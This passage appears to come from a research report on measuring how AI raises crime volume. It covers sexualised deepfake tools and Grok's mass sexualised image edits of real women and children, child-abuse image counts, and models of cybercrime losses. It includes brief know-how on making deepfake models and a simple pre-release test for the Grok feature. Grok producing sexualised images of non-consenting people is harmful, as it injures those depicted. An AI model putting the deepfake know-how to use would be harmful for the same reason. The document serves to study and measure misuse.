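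Whether 200 new offenders would matter depends on how many offenders there already were and how many attempts each newcomer makes. If 50,000 people were already committing the crime, 200 more would increase their number by 0.4%. But if each newcomer used automation to make 100 times as many attempts as an existing offender, the total number of attempts would rise by 40%.

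## Sexualised deepfakes: a crime changed by easier access

Forum posts and company reports can't show how many new offenders AI has produced. Sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, offer better evidence because many of the images and tools are public and researchers can count them. People with enough skill and patience made such images in Photoshop long before AI could generate them, but making one now takes so little skill and time that almost anyone can do it.

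### From face-swapping to a one-line request

Face-swapping software spread from late 2017. Users collected many pictures of a person, trained a program on them and laid the resulting face over a performer's in an existing video. This took time, a good graphics card and some technical confidence. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for these videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to academic research cited in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

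"Nudify" apps removed most of the work of making sexualised deepfakes. The user supplies a photo of someone clothed, and the app returns a fake nude. The first of these apps appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, is tracking cases across the country in which people use the apps to make and spread fake nudes of children. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that the offenders are often the victims' classmates.

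From 2022, people could download image-generating models such as Stable Diffusion and run them on their own computers, where no company could filter the results. Users soon began training variants of these models to depict a particular person. In late 2025, X (formerly Twitter) let users alter other people's photos by typing a request to its chatbot, Grok.

### Nearly 35,000 downloadable variants

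Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the variants that makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They chose this tag because models with it almost always produced photorealistic pictures of a real person. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. People uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

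Four-fifths of the models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which teaches an existing model a new subject by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. Online guides explained how to make such a model in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photos, using a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A closer study of 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and another site, Hugging Face, found that 96% depicted women.

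Most users didn't need even that much skill, because someone else had already trained the model. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the Civitai models, with an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. One person had uploaded 975 of the models. A few thousand people with modest technical skills had therefore widened access for a much larger group. The uploaders weren't doing it for the money, at least on the site itself, where tips for all the deepfake models totalled about $1,500.

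These figures measure access much better than volume. One person may download hundreds of models, and one model can make any number of images. Some users may never have made a sexual image. Only 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had "nude", although makers had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and point out that nobody can count what people make on their own computers.

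A search for celebrities will also miss many private individuals, though one Civitai model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the message board 4chan, describes a shift towards targets who aren't famous. It argues that earlier research overlooked this shift because such victims are scattered, their images don't spread widely and they get little public attention.

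Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, according to press reports listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). A ban can stop new downloads from the site but can't remove copies people already have.

### Grok's nine days

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users can send it public requests through its account on X. At the end of 2025, a new feature let them ask it to modify photos, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). Someone could ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini or a sexual pose, and it would post the altered picture publicly.

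On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. These totals, which come from an analytics company that collects posts on X, include harmless images.

Two groups estimated how many were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively put the share at 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI-assisted analysis on a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the scaled-up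 estimate as about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

The nonprofit's figure is higher partly because it covers men and children as well as women, and a slightly longer period. Its definition was also broad enough to include pictures of people in swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the nonprofit did not look at the original photos or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who asked for the picture themselves, as Musk apparently did.

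The nonprofit also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children. It extrapolated this from 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

Even so, the increase was too large for these problems to explain. Nobody published the sexualised share of the 311,762 images from the nine days before Musk's post, but even if all of them had been sexualised, the lower estimate of 1.8 million would still be almost six times as many. Comparing the episode with Mr. Deepfakes is harder, because a still picture of a woman in a bikini differs from an explicit video. The number of victims is also unknown, since users could alter the same woman's photo many times.

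### What happened when X restricted the feature

On 8 January, X limited image creation on Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in images. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

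X's first restriction limited the feature to paying users but didn't change what they could do with it, so it helps show how access affects volume. Volume fell afterwards, which is consistent with many users having acted on a whim and being unwilling to pay or wait. But the restriction may not explain the whole drop, because the novelty may have been wearing off by then and several governments had opened investigations, which could have made users more cautious.

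The fall in public images may also overstate the fall in abuse. X's restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app could still be used to make undressed images of real people after the second restriction. Nobody has published a count for the app or the website, so it isn't clear how many users moved there. An image that stays private may do less harm than one posted under the victim's photo, but its maker can still send it to her classmates or colleagues.

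### Why a test for new capabilities would not have flagged it

An evaluator who compared Grok with existing tools would have found that it added very little. Nudify apps had been making sexualised deepfakes for about six years, and thousands of downloadable models could produce more explicit images than Grok could. In an uplift trial, volunteers with Grok might have finished a little sooner than those with a nudify app, but their images would probably have been no more realistic. The marginal risk to any one woman from any one user would have looked small.

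Grok could also make sexualised images before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists a May 2025 press report about Grok removing women's clothes in images on X. In August, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. The surge came months later, after the editing feature launched and Musk publicised it. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

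A different kind of test would have revealed the problem in minutes. Before release, a tester could have uploaded a stranger's photo, asked Grok to show the person in a bikini and checked whether it refused. To estimate the scale, xAI would also have had to consider that the feature was free, needed only a one-sentence instruction and published the results on a large social network, all of which it could have known by then.

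It's less certain that such a warning would have changed anything. A company that deliberately offers a mode for sexual content may already have accepted some of the risk. The company frameworks described earlier also wouldn't have required action, since none sets a threshold for sexual imagery. So although the episode is good evidence that a test for new capabilities can miss this kind of harm, it is only weak evidence that the choice of test caused the harm.

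### Why counts of abuse images disagree

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual images of children online and works to have them removed. It confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). This figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

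The comparison with 2025 makes the growth look faster than it has been over a longer period. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in the combined total, so the 2024 total must have been about 7,000, nearly all still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) shows that the number of reports containing AI material more than doubled over the same period.

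| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 35% |

If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the IWF will have found nearly three times as many still images as in 2025, but less than twice as many as in 2024. Offenders seem to have moved partly from still images to video, so counting only one of them is not a reliable way to measure total volume.

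AI images still made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the charity's data for 2025. The true share is probably higher, because many AI images now look like ordinary amateur photos, and analysts often recognise one as fake only because they know the real child in it. As the tools improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs.

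A public search also won't find a picture that circulates only among pupils at one school. Children can report such images themselves through Report Remove, a British service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

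Surveys can reach young people who never report anything. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure measures how many have been victims, because many students can hear about the same image, and "experienced" could include receiving a picture of somebody else. Both surveys predate the Grok episode.

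### The jump in American reports

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. However, most of the 2025 total doesn't measure the use of AI for child abuse. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of those reports.

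Amazon had been screening data it planned to use to train its AI models. Its software compared files with a database of known abuse images of real children, removed possible matches and reported them. In a Bloomberg investigation republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon said that none of the reported material was AI-generated. The company had also set its software to flag even doubtful matches, so a high percentage were false alarms. NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because Amazon did not say where the files came from.

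These reports ended up in the AI total because the reporting form had a single box labelled "Generative AI", as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies ticked it for a new AI-made image, a user's attempt to make one, or an old photograph in a training set. At least 78% of the reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material, but when the figures came out, the press described a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

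NCMEC later published a breakdown for the full year.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's screening of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file, or altered one, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
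| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but not clear how | over 133,000 |

NCMEC has since changed the headline total on its page to more than 400,000 reports, excluding Amazon's. The number of reports that don't show how AI was involved is now above 200,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

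Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026, before this breakdown appeared, that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That may go too far, because AI-linked reports still rose about sixfold in a year when Amazon is excluded, though better reporting could explain some of this.

The companies also missed a great deal of AI material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the files they received, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000. The reporting system therefore greatly overstated the number of reports about AI-made material but understated the amount of it in the files. Measuring volume after a model's release requires knowing what each report counts and who decided to file it.

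### Why fraud may not follow the same pattern

Sexualised deepfakes show that a familiar ability can spread very quickly once a tool is free and easy to use. A fraud attempt succeeds only if the victim believes the story and sends money, and the fraudster manages to keep it. A deepfake requires nothing from the person it depicts, who may not know it exists until other people have seen it. In the formula for expected annual harm, P, the chance of success, is therefore close to 1 if the tool doesn't block the request. This means that harm rises almost directly with the number of attempts, although the harm from each image varies enormously.

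A shortage of money mules can't limit the crime either, because there is no money to move. The crime also doesn't use up a limited pool of victims, the way mass phishing may. People can learn to ignore scams, but a woman who hears about deepfakes can do little to protect herself beyond removing her photos from the internet.

Restrictions on access may also deter some offenders more than others. A subscription fee can put off someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or amuse his friends, but a fraudster who expects to earn thousands of dollars would treat it as a business expense. He could also buy a stolen account if the company banned him.

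Offenders can use deepfakes for sexual extortion. An offender usually persuades a teenager to send a nude picture, then threatens to share it unless the victim pays or sends more. In some cases NCMEC has seen, the child refused and the offender made a fake picture, then used it to demand more explicit images. The child's refusal no longer stopped the crime, but the offender still had to frighten the child into complying. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, 37% more than the year before, but it doesn't say how many involved a fake image.

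## What crime statistics and victim surveys can show

Researchers could count sexualised deepfakes because many of the images were public. Most fraud is private, so governments learn about it mainly when victims file a complaint or answer a survey. Complaints and surveys cover real harm by every kind of offender, which no controlled test does, but they are much less useful for measuring how much of that harm AI caused.

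### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from people and businesses, mostly in the United States. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025 (2.2%) were related to AI. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%). This was the FBI's first such count, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) points out, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

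The label "AI Related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. The count therefore misses victims who don't know the offender used AI. Someone who receives a fluent email from a fake supplier usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

The count may also include frauds in which nobody used AI. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes fraudsters who invite people to invest through AI trading platforms that don't exist. A victim would probably mention AI in a complaint even if the fraudsters hadn't used it. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so this error could be large.

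| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10 million (4.8%) |
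| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. AI can write these messages and phishing emails very cheaply, yet victims mention it in only about one complaint in 200. The complaints don't show whether offenders rarely use AI for these crimes or victims rarely notice it.

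The FBI favours the second explanation, at least for investment fraud. It compares the $632 million in AI-related losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the gap would look the same if most of these frauds involved no AI.

### What INTERPOL counted in Africa

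INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, gave a much higher figure a few months later. It announced in August that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

The figure comes from an INTERPOL survey of 49 African countries, 36 of which replied. The full report splits the 55% into 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". The other options were "rarely", "never" and "not sure". These are almost certainly percentages of countries, not crimes, because a single crime can't involve AI "occasionally". The percentages also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%. If so, 20 countries reported seeing AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally, and only three reported seeing it frequently.

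This is compatible with the FBI's 2.2%. If AI turned up in 2% of cases in every African country, all 36 might truthfully answer "occasionally", and INTERPOL's method would give 100%. The answers also depend on what police can recognise, and INTERPOL found that only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

According to INTERPOL's report, the number of identified victims in Africa also rose from 35,000 to 87,000 between 2024 and 2025, and reported losses rose from $192 million to $484 million. The average loss stayed at about $5,500, so the rise in losses seems to come entirely from the larger number of victims. INTERPOL attributes this increase mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception.

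But elsewhere the report describes one network in Zambia that took $300 million from 60,000 victims. If the 2025 totals include that network, the rest of the continent had about 27,000 victims and $184 million in losses, slightly less than in 2024. One police operation could therefore account for the entire increase.

### Uncounted crimes and unnoticed AI

Official figures can leave out crimes that victims don't report. They can also count a crime without linking it to AI, because nobody noticed that the offender used it.

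Few victims report cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, collects several estimates of the reporting rate. The head of the FBI's complaint centre put it at 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates about 14%, and the rate for businesses seems to be between 10% and 18%.

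Suppose offenders commit a million frauds in a year and use AI in 30% of them (both numbers are invented). One victim in ten reports the fraud, and one in fifteen victims of AI-assisted fraud realises that AI was involved. Official records would then show 100,000 frauds, with AI involved in 2,000, or 2%. A survey of every victim would count all million frauds but still put the AI share at 2%. Investigators could find the true 30% share if they recognised AI in every reported case, but they would still count only 100,000 frauds.

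Under-reporting makes the total too low, but the total can still show a trend if the same share of victims report each year. Even a small rise in that share, from 10% to 12%, would increase complaints by 20% without any additional crime.

When a victim doesn't notice that AI was used, the fraud is still included in the FBI's $20.9 billion total, but nobody can connect it to a model. Crime statistics therefore include harm from volume, which most misuse evaluations miss, but they don't show its cause. This gives a developer little reason to act on it.

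Even perfect labels wouldn't show how much crime AI had added, because some offenders who use AI would have committed the same fraud without it. If that were true of two-thirds of the AI-assisted frauds in the example, only 100,000 of the 300,000 would be additional.

### Looking for a 5% effect in the totals

An analyst could ignore the labels and look for an unexpected rise in total losses. The FBI's figures for recent years show why this is difficult.

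| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Suppose AI made 2025 losses 5% higher than they would otherwise have been. Without AI, the total would have been $19.9 billion, and losses would have grown by 20% instead of 26%. Either rate would have seemed normal after the previous four years.

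The growth rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, an effect has to be about twice that size to stand out, or roughly 35 points, which is $6 billion in a single year. The $893 million in AI-related losses is about 5% of the 2024 total, so even if AI had caused all of them, the effect would have been far too small to see.

Losses also grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared. Other changes were already making crime easier. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) explains that a market in ready-made criminal services let organised criminals with little technical expertise take up cybercrime, which increased the number of offenders and attacks. A gradual effect of AI would be hard to separate from this trend.

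The details behind the totals are more informative, but the evidence is mixed. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, complaints rose by 48% in 2025 while losses rose by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. Cheaper labour could explain this, because it would let gangs pursue people with smaller savings, but so could a greater willingness to complain among people with smaller losses. Among people aged 60 and over, however, the average loss to investment fraud of all kinds rose by about 7%, to $208,000.

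Some changes in the data are probably too large to reflect crime alone. People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 complaints with the FBI about phishing and spoofing in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, almost 17 times as many. Over the same period, APWG's worldwide count of phishing sites fell by about a quarter. The FBI's category includes text messages and phone calls, so the two counts needn't agree, but a change in how people report phishing or how the FBI classifies it seems more likely than a 17-fold increase in attempts. Such changes in reporting or classification could easily hide a 5% effect or make one appear where none exists.

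### How a few large losses distort victim surveys

Victim surveys avoid much of the under-reporting problem because researchers contact a random sample of people or businesses instead of waiting for complaints. Lukošiūtė and colleagues cite Britain's official Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, which covered 2,180 businesses. In the previous 12 months, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. Among businesses with a harmful outcome, the worst incident cost an average of £8,260.

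Together, these percentages mean that about 7% of businesses suffered a harmful breach, or roughly 150 in a sample of this size. If that share rose by a fifth the next year, the difference between the two surveys would fall just short of statistical significance, even with ideal sampling.

Estimates of total losses are even less reliable. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, point out that a small number of victims suffer most of the losses, so even a representative sample of the population may give a poor picture of losses. The surveys also rely on respondents' own unverified reports. An exaggerated answer can raise the total by any amount, while omitting a loss lowers it only by the amount actually lost. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that a few very large answers dominate the estimates in most surveys, and that one or two answers can account for more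 than half of an estimate.

This can make survey results vary widely. Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* cites the US Federal Trade Commission's estimates of the annual cost of identity theft, which fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. The article implies that the drop was not real.

A better-designed American survey has the same weakness. In 2020, Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 adults about six kinds of cybercrime. Lukošiūtė and colleagues calculate from the results that the average loss was $49 per adult, including those who lost nothing. Bank and card fraud accounted for $38 of this, so more than three-quarters of the estimate depends on the answers of the roughly 110 people, about 1% of respondents, who had lost money to it.

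If one more respondent had lost $100,000, the average would have risen by $10, or about 20%. In 2025, 18,589 people reported to the FBI that they had lost more than $100,000 in crimes involving cryptocurrency, fewer than one for every 10,000 American adults. About half of all random samples of 10,000 adults would include none of them, so two well-run surveys could differ by 20% because only one of them included such a person.

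### GovAI's estimate of the cost of cybercrime

Lukošiūtė and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime to get a baseline for judging how much harm AI might add. They had calculated 20 of the estimates themselves from other organisations' data. Published figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. One of the highest, $22.5 trillion, came from a model by the research organisation RAND and would equal about 22% of the world's economic output. The model took the share of revenue that companies had lost in unusually costly incidents and applied it to whole industries.

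For their own estimate, Lukošiūtė and colleagues combined three sources.

| Type of cost | Source | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and repairs for businesses and public bodies | British business survey, scaled up to the world | about $200 billion |
| Losses of individuals | American survey of 10,000 adults, scaled up to the world | about $200 billion |
| Prevention | Half of global spending on cybersecurity | about $100 billion |
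| Total | | about $500 billion |

They give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is wide partly because several steps depend on judgement. For example, the British survey records only the cost of each firm's worst incident, so they multiplied that cost by three to allow for the others. They also assumed that the six crimes in the American survey make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, although they give a figure of 14% for 2024. Using 14% would raise the estimate for individuals to nearly $450 billion.

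If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. Lukošiūtė and colleagues take $100 billion as the level of damage that some company frameworks treat as catastrophic, and they note that offenders could cause it by using existing methods more efficiently. This is their most important result for misuse evaluations, because a model that gave no one a new ability could still lead to damage on the scale that the frameworks are supposed to prevent.

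The 20% figure depends on an uncertain estimate of what cybercrime already costs. An extra $100 billion would be a rise of only 10% if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, but 100% if it costs $100 billion. OpenAI's framework refers to "hundreds of billions" of dollars, and adding $200 billion would take a 40% rise from the central estimate. But the estimate leaves out psychological harm and the loss of trust in online services, so a smaller rise might be enough if those counted. Later work on thresholds, such as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), builds on this baseline.

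The scale of cybercrime's damage also isn't enough to bring it under OpenAI's framework, which covers severe harm only if it is immediate or can't be remedied. Lukošiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents, and suggest that the focus on sudden catastrophes may create a blind spot.

Their other main finding is that nobody could directly detect such a rise with present data, because the uncertainty in the total is several times larger than the $100 billion increase.

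Even with a wide interval, repeating the same surveys every year could reveal a change because many of the errors would stay constant, just as scales that always read five kilograms too high still show whether someone has gained weight. But the American survey dates from 2020, and the British one, though annual, is too small to reliably detect a 20% rise in the share of businesses harmed. Lukošiūtė and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several more specific signs of AI use in crime.

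Better defences also make total losses harder to interpret. If filters stopped every additional attack that AI made possible, an analyst looking only at losses might conclude that AI had made no difference to criminals.

An enormous increase would be hard to miss, however. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If AI had made online fraud ten times as costly over those years, reported losses would have risen much more than that unless victims had largely stopped reporting or other kinds of fraud had collapsed, and there is no sign of either.

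## Ways to measure aggregate harm

A modest effect of AI on crime would not show up in the annual totals. Researchers can instead estimate each part of the formula separately, or look for a change in one kind of crime when people gain or lose access to an AI tool.

### A model of offenders, attempts, stages and damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates annual harm by multiplying the number of offenders, the attempts each one makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The first two factors replace N in the formula E = N × P × h, so the model can distinguish newcomers joining a crime from established gangs attacking more often.

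Researchers modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur with a $1,000 budget to espionage by a leading state. They first estimated the harm each would cause without AI. For ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, they estimated that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total is $102 million a year.

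The success rate is low because a gang must complete every stage of the attack. Murray and colleagues took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. A gang with a 90% chance of collecting the victim's files and an 80% chance of locking them still usually fails, because it must also break in, gain control of the network and avoid being cut off.

The figure of ten gangs comes from a chain of rough estimates. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 of them had around ten members each. They assumed that 40% of those 200 attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock files, and that 29% of those break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. Their plausible range is one to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, for a total of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

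### How experts estimated the effect of AI

No data set shows how these numbers change when gangs use AI, so Murray and colleagues asked experts, using a method called a Delphi study. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking problems of increasing difficulty and estimated how each part of the model would change if gangs had an AI system that could solve them. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their disagreements and answered again.

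Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates for a single kind of attack, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware example. For the other eight kinds, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for plausibility.

Human and simulated experts both estimated values for the ransomware example. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, so volume is one of the parts of the model that experts find hardest to estimate.

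The simulated experts estimated that the AI of October 2025 would raise the most likely number of gangs from 10 to about 12, and each gang's attempts from 200 to about 215. For an AI system that could solve every problem in both hacking tests, they estimated about 18 gangs and 250 attempts each.

No single factor explained most of the added harm across the nine kinds of attack. Volume grew most in two cases with relatively unskilled attackers: invoice fraud by amateurs, and data theft using passwords bought from other criminals. This seems to support the idea that AI increases low-skill crime, but only weakly, because both tests consist of hacking problems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no test of deceiving people. Their figure for amateur fraud is a language model's rough estimate of how skill at hacking puzzles translates into fraud.

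The model also assumes that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### A worldwide estimate of $67.9 billion

Anterola, Ball and colleagues estimate total worldwide harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They start from GovAI's baseline of $500 billion a year and divide it among five tiers of attacker, from low-skill criminals who attack in bulk (tier 1) to attackers with the abilities of a state (tier 5). They then ask how much harm Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it through a public service.

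They express the added volume as a fraction of existing attempts. For example, they assume that criminals already make 80 million attempts a year to steal account passwords by phishing, and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The table adds up similar calculations for ten kinds of attack, two in each tier.

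| Tier | Kinds of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Password phishing; common malware | $120 billion | 15–20% | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Business email compromise; rented ransomware | $140 billion | 10–15% | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against larger companies | $150 billion | 10% | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | $0.2 billion |
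| 5 | Disruption of infrastructure; national-scale attacks | $30 billion | 2% | under $0.1 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | | $67.9 billion |

The two lowest tiers account for about 73% of the added harm, and a test of advanced hacking would miss nearly all of that. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten tries. This result affects only tier 3 in the calculation, so a model that failed every time would still add $49.9 billion in harm.

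That conclusion follows from how Anterola and colleagues set up the calculation. They linked the network test only to tier 3 and gave the lower tiers the same growth whatever the test result. They also chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to make the baseline total $500 billion. They warn that the dominance of low-skill crime is "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

### How much the total depends on its assumptions

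*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns when a model should refuse a request, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that cyber risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable attackers. If half of the baseline harm in tiers 1 and 2 belonged in tiers 4 and 5 instead, the added harm would fall from $67.9 billion to about $43 billion, and the low-skill share from 73% to 57%. Low-skill crime would still account for most of it because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds a much larger fraction of attempts in the lower tiers, though nobody has measured those fractions.

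Crime data can at least test some of the other inputs. The calculation uses $250,000 as the cost of a successful business email compromise, but losses reported to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $123,000 per complaint. Using the FBI's average would halve the $15 billion that this crime contributes, though that average may leave out some of victims' recovery costs. The $500 billion baseline also includes about $100 billion of spending on prevention, which the calculation counts as damage from successful attacks.

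Other choices make the total too low. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI-assisted attempts in the first three tiers succeed more often than ordinary ones, but they apply the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If established criminals improved by the same amount, the added harm would be nearly $100 billion higher. Full automation could also make the volume of attacks depend on computing power instead of the number of criminals, and the assumed 20% increase in attempts might then be far too low.

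AI-assisted defence could substantially reduce the added harm. Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders gain nothing from AI in their $67.9 billion estimate, but they also calculate what would happen if better defence cancelled part of the added harm in the two lowest tiers.

| Added low-skill harm that defence cancels | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
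| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | about $18.3 billion |

They judge, without measurements, that AI-assisted defence is most mature against phishing and common malware, where most of the added harm lies. Defence could also prevent some of the harm that existed before AI. If it prevented a little over a fifth of all low-skill harm, old and new, cybercrime as a whole would be no more damaging than it was before AI.

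### How far safeguards would have to cut access

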